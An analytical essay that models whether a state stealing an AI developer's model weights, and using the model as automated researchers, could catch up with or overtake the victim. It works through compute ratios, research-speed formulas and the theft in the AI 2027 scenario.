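# Whether a thief could overtake an AI developer by stealing its automated researchers

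## Settle what was stolen and what would count as overtaking

Model weight theft is the unauthorised copying of a trained AI model from the company that developed it. A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model does its tasks well. Anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run the model. AI companies now use their own models to help build better ones, which could make a stolen model more valuable. A rival that steals a model able to do AI research can also use it as a workforce for building the next model. Some writers conclude that a state well behind in AI could use such a theft to draw level with the leading developer, or even pass it. They usually have an American company in mind as the victim and China as the thief, although the reasoning applies to any state or rival firm.

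### What the thief has in hand

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a model is "just a large file of numbers on a server", but that file alone is not enough to run the model. In *How useful could stolen AI model weights be*, a forum discussion, one participant guessed that someone with only a list of named blocks of numbers would need anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years to make the model work, depending on how many new features its design has. The same participant thought this case unrealistic, since thieves who reach the weights would probably reach important parts of the code too. "Stealing the weights" has therefore become shorthand for taking the weights along with the minimum code and detail needed to run them.

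Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished knowledge of how to train and run models well, are a separate asset from the weights. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a quick blog post on the motives for such a theft, Banerjee argues that the weights reveal little beyond a model's architecture (the layout of its computations), unless the model learned from its developer's internal documents and might repeat their contents to anyone who asked. A reader replied that current frontier models do not give away all the insights behind their own training. Banerjee also suspects that an attacker good enough to get the weights has probably taken many of the secrets already, which seems the more important qualification. A thief with only the weights can run the current model but must use its own methods to train a better one. If those methods are years behind the victim's, the thief has to use the stolen model to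 help rediscover what it lacks. Aschenbrenner thought that if American companies kept their secrets, the advantage could be equivalent to having ten to a hundred times more compute (the chips available for AI work).

### How a model does AI research

Much of the work of building a frontier model is engineering. *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes this engineering as writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Researchers also have to decide which ideas are worth testing and what the results mean. A model takes part in this work as an agent, a program that receives a goal, writes code, runs it, reads the output and tries again.

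Two benchmarks give a rough idea of how capable automated researchers are. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and requires it to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and, by Anthropic's account, had saturated the test fifteen months later. PostTrainBench is closer to the job itself. It gives an agent another model to improve, with one chip and ten hours to do it. In his newsletter, *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives the scores as 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, 23.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, and 44.7% for a later system that the startup Intology built around Claude Opus 5. The human baseline is 51.1%.

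Automated researchers are copies of a model that do a substantial part of AI research and engineering with little human help. They need chips, and so does everything they try. A developer's compute has three main uses:

- Training is the long run that produces a new model.
- Experiments are the many smaller runs in which researchers, human or automated, find out whether an idea works.
- Inference is running a finished model, either to answer customers or to power the developer's own automated researchers.

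Research compute is all of this except the share that serves customers. Aschenbrenner expected inference fleets to grow much larger than training clusters, with overwhelming pressure to switch them to running automated researchers once those existed. More compute does seem to improve results. On its own variant of PostTrainBench, without the usual limit, Intology gave its system more than 4,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, and the score rose to 51.6%, just past the human baseline.

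### What a progress multiplier measures

A developer's progress multiplier is how many times faster its algorithms improve with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 5, a year's algorithmic progress takes about ten weeks. The multiplier is easy to confuse with the speed-up in the whole company's progress or in its staff's work, and the three numbers can differ greatly.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster algorithms must improve for the overall pace of AI progress to double. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year, and AI doubles the total from two units to four while training compute keeps growing as before. Algorithms must then contribute three units instead of one, a multiplier of 3. If algorithms normally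 supply two-thirds of progress, the multiplier is 2.5. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the inputs are uncertain.

Labour has to speed up by more again, since new algorithms come from people (or agents) and experiments together. Cotra assumes a simple formula, of the kind economists call Cobb–Douglas, in which both count equally:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

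With experiment compute unchanged, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, but warns that the figure is very uncertain.

Stolen weights supply only the labour. The thief needs its own chips to run the copies and their experiments. Under the same formula, a thief that matched the victim's labour but had only a quarter of its experiment compute would improve its algorithms at half the victim's speed. A multiplier measured at the victim's company shows how much the model helps that company, and may not hold for the thief.

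### Narrowing the gap, drawing level and passing

After a theft, the thief may narrow the gap, catch up by reaching the victim's present level, or overtake by passing the victim and staying ahead long enough to matter. People mix these up. Suppose, for example, the thief was 24 months behind, counted in months of the victim's own work, and the victim has moved two months beyond the stolen version by the time the thief gets it running. What happens over the next year then depends on how fast the thief does research compared with the victim.

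| Thief's research speed (victim = 1) | Thief's progress in 12 months | Position after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months' worth | 8 months behind |
| 1 | 12 months' worth | 2 months behind |
| 1.25 | 15 months' worth | 1 month ahead, having drawn level after 8 months |

In every row, the theft removes at least two-thirds of the original gap, and the thief ends the year ahead of where the victim was on the day the stolen model started running. Either fact could accurately be reported as a leap forward, but the thief passes the victim only in the last row, where it leads by one month after a year. Whether that would count as overtaking depends on what the thief could do with a month's lead.

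### Two early statements

Aschenbrenner's 2024 claim was mostly about catching up. He wrote that an adversary need only steal the file of model weights to match the developer's money, talent and years of work. He most feared a theft on the cusp of an intelligence explosion, a period in which automated researchers improve AI at a growing pace. China could then automate its own research even from far behind, and "any lead the US had would vanish". He thought stealing GPT-4, the leading model of the time, would do China little good without the recipe behind it.

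He also argued that being on par might be enough for China to overtake the United States and win, because he expected it to be able to build data centres faster and to proceed with less caution. Both claims are about the thief's country and need separate evidence. He thought the United States might instead stay barely ahead, but considered this dangerous too, since a lead of one or two months would leave no time for the safety work that a lead of one or two years would allow. So most of his case for better security holds even if overtaking is implausible. His claim that China would need only the stolen weights to automate research is weaker, because it ignores the chips needed for experiments.

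Banerjee's post has the stronger wording on overtaking. He imagines that OpenAI is using a future GPT-8 internally, with a research multiplier of 5. Attackers steal the model and run it internally to speed up their own research fivefold, which "would make it dramatically easier for a lagging country to leapfrog". Overtaking would certainly be easier than before the theft, when a laggard working at its old pace would have no prospect of catching a rival working five times as fast. But OpenAI would still have GPT-8, so the two speedups may cancel out. The example also assumes that the thief gets the full factor of 5 from the model.

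He sees much less value in stealing a model that is already on the market. A state such as Russia lacks the chips and scale to undercut the developer's prices, and few buyers would pay much for a copy if open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only a couple of months behind. A thief might still want a released model for misuse, because its safeguards can be removed. But by his argument, the unreleased model is the one that matters for the race between developers.

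### How far open-weight models trail

The lag is somewhat longer than Banerjee supposed. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an aggregate score of model capability. In October 2025 the institute had put the lag at about three months. The average gap since January 2026 was 8 points, similar to the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, put the lag on cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026.

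These figures may be too small. *How far behind are open models?* compared public with private tests and found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applied to Epoch's average, four months would become seven or eight. Estimates of how far China trails the United States are also unsettled, and they are relevant because Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* cites both former White House adviser David Sacks, who puts the American lead at six to nine months, and a Stanford report that finds the lead largely gone.

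By any of these figures, a thief who steals a released model gains months, not years, and loses some of them getting the model running. But Epoch's comparison doesn't cover models that companies keep to themselves. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A thief who took one of those would gain more than the open-weight lag suggests.

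### How far research automation has come

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The figure counts work that Claude leads under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate that work. OpenAI announced the same month that it had developed an "automated research intern", meaning a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

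Neither announcement gives the speed of progress, which matters more for a theft. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated in September that it was progressing at least 1.5 times as fast as before, in the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for Claude Opus 5.5. The card for Haiku 5.5 later put the figure at 1.7. After eleven weeks inside the company, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which included unreleased models, the factor was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It attributed about 80% of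 the acceleration to AI but warned that this figure is very uncertain, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

The number could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the real improvement, and progress in the comparison years may have been unusually slow. But automating more of the research could push the pace higher than METR estimated. In informal polls, employees with the best internal model put their own productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI, close to Cotra's ten, but METR treated such answers as very weak evidence. Outsiders can't check much of the other evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended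 the redactions by saying that disclosure "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is testimony from a developer, though an interested one, that algorithmic secrets have a value to rivals apart from the weights.

By Cotra's arithmetic, a doubled pace would mean a progress multiplier of roughly 2 to 3 at Anthropic, about half the 5 that Banerjee imagines. Anthropic's staff told METR that they still use the models mainly as assistants, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. A thief who stole such a model today would therefore need its own capable researchers for the model to assist.

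Anyone judging a particular theft has to put a number, or at least a range, on each of these:

1. the starting gap, meaning how many months of its own work the victim has done beyond the stolen version when the thief gets it running, and the speed ratio, meaning the thief's research speed divided by the victim's when both use the same model
2. how much the stolen model raises the thief's progress multiplier, for which the theft in the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* offers a worked figure
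3. the compute on each side
4. the share of its nation's chips that a state could gather into one project
5. the share of the victim's compute that customers take up
6. the time and compute that the thief saves by skipping safety work
7. how far, and for how long, the victim slows down
8. the chance that the thief steals again, or finds better ideas than the victim has

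## Start from the case where both sides have the same model

Copying a model leaves the original with its owner, so in Banerjee's example OpenAI keeps its own fivefold speed-up. The argument from symmetric acceleration is that a stolen model therefore speeds up both sides equally, so the theft cannot change who is ahead.

The argument looks even stronger as time passes. While the thief gets the stolen model running, the victim does months of further work that the thief does not have. The victim then continues its research with a better model than the stolen one, and keeps improving it. If the two sides progress at the same pace, the thief repeats each of the victim's advances a few months late and never overtakes it. The theft may still have helped the thief enormously, but only by narrowing the gap. Some warnings about theft claim only that the thief could catch up. The Cipher Brief's *Helping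 the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that stolen models could bring China "long-term technological parity" with the United States.

Anyone who thinks the thief could overtake the victim has to explain what would make the thief faster when both use the same model. A more powerful stolen model isn't a reason, because the victim has it too.

### Rough equality, except in compute

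Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion in *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*. Strong releases by the Chinese company DeepSeek had persuaded some people that China was closer behind than they had thought. Greenblatt changed his mind only a little, because he already expected American companies to have inadequate security if very capable AI arrived soon, and China to steal their models and algorithmic secrets. If DeepSeek had been in the lead and kept its models closed, he would have expected the United States to steal from it.

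He thought theft was likely at two stages, first when models can speed up the labour of AI research tenfold and later when they outperform top human experts. He expected security to hold only for models far beyond human ability. After these thefts, both countries would have models that can fully substitute for human experts, and the remaining differences would be compute, adaptation time (how long the thief needs to put a stolen model to work) and utilisation (how well each side uses its AI). He considered compute the most important, since the AI systems can help shorten adaptation and improve utilisation. He concluded that export controls on chips matter a great deal and must cover chips for running models as well as training them.

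*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) supports this by noting that a thief who takes the weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay to run the model. If developers get more of their results by running models for longer, and less by training bigger ones, stealing the weights saves the thief less.

Greenblatt gives no numbers for any of this, and his view depends on the secrets leaking along with the weights. His view also allows for overtaking, since a thief with more research compute should pull ahead if the two sides are otherwise equal. Estimating how much more compute the thief would need requires a calculation.

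### A simple model of the race

Economists have a standard way to describe how research effort turns into better technology, which Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply it to AI:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is how efficiently the algorithms use training compute, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. E is research compute. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how strongly extra research compute speeds up research. At λ = 1, twice the compute doubles the speed, while at λ = 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times the compute. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the algorithms improve. The constant k is the same for everyone.

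The model below is a simplification for comparing a thief with its victim, not a published forecast. Whitfill and colleagues count only experiment compute, but here E also includes the chips that run automated researchers. The thief has the victim's algorithmic secrets as well as the weights, so both sides are on the same curve. For now, each side's research compute stays constant.

Moving everything that depends on A to the left gives:

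dA ÷ (k × A^(1−β)) = E^λ × dt

The left side is the amount of research work needed to get from one level of algorithms to the next. It depends on the level and not on who does the work. Now count this work in months at the victim's speed. The victim does one month of work per month, and the thief does ρ (rho) months of work per month, where

ρ = (thief's E ÷ victim's E)^λ

This is the speed ratio, and nothing about the stolen model appears in it.

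AI's help with research also belongs on the left side of the equation. Better algorithms make automated researchers more capable or cheaper to run, which speeds up the next improvement. This feedback replaces A^(1−β) with another function of A. Whatever that function is, it is the same for the thief and the victim, so it cancels.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a leading and a following country, takes the same step. It uses a research law of this form and finds that research productivity "drops out" of the comparison when the two countries have equal capability. The results hold for any positive relation between a model's capability and its usefulness in research.

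Much of the debate about an intelligence explosion therefore has no bearing on who reaches a given level first. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips. They find that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%, and estimate very roughly that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. Whether the true figure is 9% or 20% matters greatly for the world, but in this model it doesn't affect who arrives first, provided it is the same for both sides.

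Three results follow. Let d be the starting gap, in months of the victim's work.

- If ρ is above 1, the thief draws level after d ÷ (ρ − 1) months and leads from then on.
- If ρ is below 1, the thief falls further behind, and its lag after t months is d + (1 − ρ) × t.
- If some decisive capability lies N months of the victim's work past the stolen version, the victim has N − d months left and the thief needs N ÷ ρ months. The thief gets there first only if ρ is greater than N ÷ (N − d).

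At exactly ρ = 1 the thief stays d months behind for good, as the argument from symmetric acceleration predicts.

So a thief who works faster than the victim can still lose if the race has a finish line. The shorter the race, the faster the thief must be. If the thief starts three months behind, it must work twice as fast when the decisive capability is six months of work past the stolen version, a third faster when it is twelve months, and a seventh faster when it is twenty-four. The theft Aschenbrenner feared most, one just before an intelligence explosion, leaves the thief little time to close even a small gap. But that is also when theft most helps a laggard avoid being left far behind, so his worry about catching up still stands.

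### A worked example

Suppose the thief starts three months behind, the decisive capability is twelve months of the victim's work past the stolen version, and the thief works 1.5 times as fast as the victim. The thief gains half a month of work every month, so it catches up at month 6, when both sides are nine months of work past the stolen version. It reaches the decisive capability at month 8, while the victim, which had nine months of work left at the start, reaches it at month 9. The thief wins by a month, or by less if it needs longer than expected to get the model running.

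Now suppose the thief works at half the victim's speed. When the victim finishes at month 9, the thief has done four and a half months of work and has seven and a half left. At half speed, the rest takes another fifteen months, so the thief finishes at month 24. It keeps falling behind even though the theft gave it a model it could not have built.

The compute the thief needs for either speed depends on λ. The table shows the month in which the thief reaches the decisive capability in this example, at two values of λ. The victim always reaches it in month 9.

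| Thief's research compute (victim = 1) | ρ if λ = 1 | Thief arrives | ρ if λ = 0.5 | Thief arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | month 48 | 0.5 | month 24 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | month 24 | 0.71 | month 17 |
| 1 | 1 | month 12 | 1 | month 12 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | month 8 | 1.22 | month 9.8 |
| 2.25 | 2.25 | month 5.3 | 1.5 | month 8 |

A lower λ pulls every speed ratio towards 1, so a thief with few chips loses by less and a thief with many needs a larger advantage to win. To arrive first, the thief needs more than 1.33 times the victim's research compute at λ = 1 and more than 1.78 times at λ = 0.5. With 1.5 times the victim's research compute, it therefore wins at λ = 1 and loses at λ = 0.5. A thief with less research compute than the victim never arrives first.

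### When both sides keep adding chips

Research compute grows over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips increases about 3.3 times a year, doubling every seven months. If both sides' compute grows at the same rate, the ratio of their research speeds stays the same, but each side does more research every month than the month before.

A faster thief catches up sooner when research capacity is growing on both sides. If that capacity (E^λ) doubles every year, as in Gan's calibration, and the starting gap is again three months, a thief working 1.5 times as fast catches up after about 4.8 months, instead of the 6 months it would take with constant capacity.

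If compute keeps growing, a slower thief's lag eventually stops widening. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) derives what he calls the replay identity, which says that when compute is growing, a lab that starts late can follow exactly the same development path with a smaller share of its chips. If compute grows fourfold each year, as he assumes, a twelve-month delay cuts the share needed from one half to one eighth. Similarly, at that growth rate, a thief with a quarter of the victim's research compute has what the victim had a year ago, so in the long run it progresses as the victim did a year ago. A starting gap of three months grows towards twelve and levels off there. With half the victim's research compute, the lag settles at six months.

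This long-run lag depends on the ratio of the two sides' compute and on how fast compute grows, but not on the starting gap. λ affects only how quickly the lag reaches its long-run value. On these assumptions, a single theft by the weaker side brings it closer to the victim than its chips can sustain, and the lag then grows back. If the decisive capability is less than a year away, the lag may grow back too slowly to matter.

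In another of Gan's calculations, having fewer chips causes less delay because compute is growing. In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a lab takes 18 months to get from a model that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Halving the share of compute that the lab gives to research lengthens this to 22.1 months. With constant compute and the same exponent of 0.5, it would take about 25 months.

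But the gap in capability can widen even if the lag in months stays the same. In that calibration, the first half of the capability index takes about 15 months and the second half only 3, so a thief three months behind would be only halfway when the victim finished.

### What is known about λ

Growth economists call λ the "stepping-on-toes" parameter. When many researchers work in parallel, some duplicate each other's work, so doubling the effort less than doubles the progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) restricts λ to values above 0 and no greater than 1 for this reason. Thousands of copies of one model may well duplicate each other's work more than human researchers do, since they would tend to have the same ideas, although better coordination could offset this.

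Published work mostly assumes a value. Gan uses 0.5 in all three papers and calls it an assumption. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75, following the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues. Their estimates come from the whole American economy between 1930 and 2015 and concern numbers of researchers, not chips.

Direct estimates are scarce because the historical record fixes only a ratio. When compute and algorithms both grow at steady rates, the law reduces to:

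growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

Past growth therefore lets us estimate λ ÷ β but not λ itself. For OpenAI, Whitfill and colleagues use a ratio of about 0.95, taken from earlier work by Ho and Whitfill that also counts human researchers as an input. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a ratio of about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They warn that they don't know how developers divide their spending between staff, experiments and automated researchers.

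A λ/β ratio near 1 could come from λ = 1 with β = 1, or from λ = 0.5 with β = 0.5. In the economy-wide figures, the estimated β is 3.1 at λ = 1 and 2.4 at λ = 0.75. The ratio is 0.32 in the first case and 0.31 in the second, so the same history fits both values of λ. But a thief with half the victim's research compute would work at 0.5 times the victim's speed if λ = 1 and at 0.59 times if λ = 0.75.

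Separating the two would take a change in research effort that departs from the steady trend. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or twice both. The answer for doubling both would roughly indicate λ, which would be 1 if progress doubled and 0.5 if it rose by 41%. Until someone collects such answers, it makes sense to work out each case with λ at both 0.5 and 1 and check whether the conclusion changes.

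### Where the two speed-ups stop cancelling

The cancellation is only as good as its assumptions, and four of them look doubtful.

**The sides may differ in something the thief did not steal.** The obvious difference is compute. The speed ratio already accounts for its effect on research, but a model's capability also depends on the compute used to train it. A thief with half the victim's training compute needs algorithms twice as efficient to train an equally capable model. Even if its algorithms are as good as the victim's, its next generation of automated researchers will therefore be worse, and from then on the two sides' progress will no longer follow the same curve.

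Revenue also favors the victim. Cunningham and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. The victim can sell its model openly, while a thief would probably earn much less from the copy. A state, however, can pay for chips without revenue from the model.

The model also does not fit a thief without the algorithmic secrets, because it uses a single quantity, A, for both the automated workforce and the methods for improving it. Until this thief rediscovers those secrets, its starting gap is much longer than the few months since the theft, and Greenblatt's equality does not hold.

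**The victim may be unable to use its own model freely.** Customers use some of its chips, safety testing delays its next model, and a government or its own managers may slow it down. Each of these raises ρ without any improvement by the thief. At λ = 1, a thief with 60% of the research compute that the victim could have works at 0.6 times the victim's speed. If the victim then moves half of its research compute to other uses, the ratio rises to 1.2, and the thief will pass it if the race goes on long enough. With a three-month starting gap, that takes fifteen months, so the victim would still finish first in the worked example.

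Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* gives a general condition under which a follower passes the leader only if the leader progresses more slowly than the follower would through its own research. In his calibration, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed at the same capability, so the leader can cut the share of its compute that goes to research from 50% to under 1% and still stay ahead.

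That result depends on the 13%, which nobody has measured. Gan fits it to two judgements by the AI Futures Project: that the leading country is four to eight months ahead (he uses six), and that its rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. With his exponent of 0.5, a speed of 13% corresponds to less than 2% of the leader's research compute, which seems very low for a state able to run a stolen frontier model at scale. Gan also considers a rival at 42% of the leader's speed. By the same formula, the leader must then keep about 9% of its compute in research. If the rival matches the leader's speed, the leader must keep the full 50% in research, and after any slowdown it eventually loses its position.

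**The thief may have the victim's secrets while the victim has none of the thief's.** But leakage alone does not put the thief ahead. In Gan's model, leakage closes a share of the remaining gap each month, so the follower's gains shrink as it gets closer and stop once it is ahead. A government that slows its own companies would also leave rivals with "worse algorithms and models" to steal, as AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts it.

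A thief close behind the victim may have found improvements that the victim lacks. Once it adds the victim's secrets to them, its algorithms may be better than the victim's on the first day. If so, d is negative in the formulas, and the thief is ahead without being any faster. This seems unlikely for a thief that was years behind, but much less unlikely for one that was nearly level.

**Compute and AI labour may not separate as the law requires.** The speed ratio treats research compute as a single quantity with a single exponent, which is reasonable if automated researchers do all the work. Under Cotra's formula, a thief with equal labour but a quarter of the victim's experiment compute works at half the victim's speed. But if the labour consists of automated researchers, the thief has to run them on the same small stock of chips. With a quarter of the victim's compute for both labour and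 experiments, the formula gives √(¼ × ¼), or a quarter of the victim's speed, which matches the result for λ = 1.

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the law, with a weight of about 0.67 on labour and 0.33 on experiment compute. A thief with as many good researchers as the victim and half the compute would then work at about 0.8 times the victim's speed at λ = 1, rather than 0.5 times. So chips probably matter less to a thief who steals an assistant for human researchers than to one who steals a model that can replace them. This fits Greenblatt's emphasis on compute, since he has the second kind of model in mind.

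The error could also go the other way. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider the possibility that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the frontier model itself. The number they can run is their research compute divided by the compute of one frontier training run, adjusted for how well smaller tests predict larger ones. Better algorithms don't raise that number, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiments and the training run in the same proportion. A thief with enough chips for only one or two such experiments at a time could have thousands of highly capable automated researchers waiting for results. The stolen model would then be less useful to the thief than to the victim, and the thief's speed ratio would be lower than the formula gives.

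The evidence does not yet show how serious this is. Whitfill and Wu also tried to estimate how easily labour can substitute for experiment compute, with results that Cunningham and colleagues describe as inconclusive. In a research note for METR (2026), two members of the Cunningham team say that the most uncertain link in their model is how much a more capable AI speeds up algorithmic progress, and they describe their calibration as very loose. The uncertainty is worse for a theft, because the outcome depends on whether that link is equally strong at two organisations with different chips and staff, and even the best data from the victim covers only one of them.

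## Test the arithmetic on the theft in AI 2027

The most detailed published account of a thief using a stolen model is fictional. *AI 2027* (April 2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, presents a forecast of how AI might develop as a month-by-month story. It draws on trend extrapolation, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It isn't evidence of what a theft would achieve, but it gives figures for each side's compute, speed and lag, so a reader can check whether they are consistent.

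AI 2027 warns that its forecast is much less grounded after 2026, and that progress during 2027, when everything about the theft takes place, could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than in the story.

### What happens in the story

OpenBrain, a fictional American company, leads the field, and DeepCent is the leading Chinese company. In mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. The Chinese government starts to merge the country's AI research around DeepCent. Its intelligence agencies think they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. So the leadership has to choose between stealing the current model, Agent-1, and waiting for a better one.

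In AI 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-2 by January 2027, which triples the pace of its algorithmic progress. China steals Agent-2 in February, and OpenBrain notices straight away. While DeepCent works to get the stolen model running efficiently, OpenBrain uses thousands of copies of the same model to develop Agent-3, and by June its progress multiplier has risen from 3 to 10.

In August 2027, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's compute and DeepCent has 10%. DeepCent is two months behind and moves at half OpenBrain's pace, which AI 2027 attributes mainly to its lack of compute. DeepCent's multiplier is 10, and OpenBrain's is 25. AI 2027 expects the gap to widen, partly because of new American limits on chip exports. DeepCent does not pass OpenBrain before October, when the story splits into two endings.

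*Security Forecast*, by AI 2027 coauthor Dean (2025), lists multipliers for both companies at several dates. The last column below, added here, estimates how long before each date OpenBrain had the multiplier that DeepCent has on that date, assuming that OpenBrain's multiplier grew at a steady rate between the listed dates.

| Date | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier | DeepCent's lag (months) |
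|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | about 8 |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | about 1 |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | about 2 |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | about 2 |

DeepCent's multiplier rises from 1.5 to 4 in the four months around the theft, although part of that rise would have come from its own work. Its multiplier is 80% of its victim's two months after the theft, 40% by August, and 20% by December.

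Measuring DeepCent's lag in months makes the theft look more successful than it is. The eight-month lag in December 2026 equals about 14 months of progress at the pace OpenBrain would keep without AI. The two-month lag in August 2027 equals nearly three years of such progress, because AI has multiplied OpenBrain's pace by an average of around 16 since June. So the theft cuts the lag by three-quarters, but six months later the gap between the two companies' algorithms is larger than it was before the theft.

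### Half the compute, half the speed

With half of OpenBrain's compute, DeepCent should have 0.5 times OpenBrain's speed at λ = 1 and 0.71 times at λ = 0.5, if both companies put the same share of their compute into research. The "half the pace" in AI 2027 therefore matches λ = 1.

It does so only if AI 2027 was comparing the companies at the same level of AI. DeepCent would be slower than OpenBrain even without AI, since it has fewer chips for experiments. If its unaided pace is half of OpenBrain's, a multiplier of 10 gives it half the speed OpenBrain had in June, when OpenBrain's multiplier was also 10. The speed ratio compares the companies in this way. In August, though, DeepCent would be running at only a fifth of OpenBrain's August speed.

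The result is stranger if "half the pace" means half of OpenBrain's pace on the same day. DeepCent would then be progressing at 12.5 times OpenBrain's unaided pace, faster than OpenBrain itself was in June. A company with half the chips and equally good models shouldn't be able to do that, and it would contradict AI 2027's explanation that DeepCent is slow because it lacks compute. "Half the pace" may also be a rougher figure than either reading assumes. The rest of this test uses a speed ratio of 0.5, which fits the other figures best.

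DeepCent could hardly have had Agent-2 running well before March, so by August it has had about five months of research with the model. The lag after five months at a ratio of 0.5 is:

d + (1 − 0.5) × 5 = d + 2.5 months

If DeepCent needed a month to get the model running, the starting gap d is one month and the lag in August should be 3.5 months, compared with two in the story. Even with no starting gap, the lag should be 2.5 months.

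Growing compute and a lower λ both shorten the lag somewhat. The table uses growth of 3.3 times a year.

| Speed ratio | Research compute | Lag in August, no starting gap | Lag in August, one-month starting gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (λ = 1) | constant | 2.5 months | 3.5 months |
| 0.5 (λ = 1) | growing | 2.2 months | 2.9 months |
| 0.71 (λ = 0.5) | constant | 1.5 months | 2.5 months |
| 0.71 (λ = 0.5) | growing | 1.3 months | 2.2 months |

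A two-month lag is quite plausible at λ = 0.5, but DeepCent would then be working at 71% of OpenBrain's speed, not half. At half speed, every version of the calculation gives more than two months. The error is probably larger than the table shows, because DeepCent does not have 10% of the world's compute for the whole period. The group of companies it leads had almost half of China's compute in mid-2026 and almost all of it only by August 2027. Unless OpenBrain's share was growing just as quickly, DeepCent's speed ratio would have been lower in the spring than in August.

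### What the spies would have to supply

The formula covers only the research that DeepCent does itself. In the story, DeepCent's spies also pass on algorithmic secrets, which could explain why the lag is shorter than the formula gives.

By August, DeepCent has reached the point OpenBrain reached in June, which is four months of OpenBrain's work beyond the stolen version. If DeepCent got Agent-2 running in March, its own research has covered 2.5 of those months. The spies would have to supply the other 1.5, or about 0.9 if compute is growing. That is a lot for a few people to supply, but not absurd. In Dean's forecast, the number of compromised OpenBrain employees with access to the most valuable secrets falls from 20 in December 2026 to three in April 2027 and one in August. But AI 2027 notes that many secrets are simple enough to pass on by word of mouth, and OpenBrain's progress that spring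 depends on a few large ideas. Before China loses its last spy, it learns the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4.

However, a company that knows how OpenBrain built Agent-3 must still train its own version, and DeepCent has half as much compute for that as OpenBrain. So to gain the equivalent of 1.5 months of OpenBrain's work, DeepCent would probably need secrets worth more than 1.5 months.

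The lag after August is harder to explain. American surveillance catches the last spy that month, and from then on DeepCent has to rely on its own research and what it already knows. At half speed, its lag should grow by about half a month every month. Yet in September and October, OpenBrain's executives still think DeepCent is two months behind, and Dean's multipliers imply about the same lag in December. The plans for Agent-4 might have helped DeepCent keep pace for a while, since OpenBrain finished that model only in September, but probably not until the end of the year. AI 2027's prediction that the gap would lengthen fits the formula better than the scenario's figures do.

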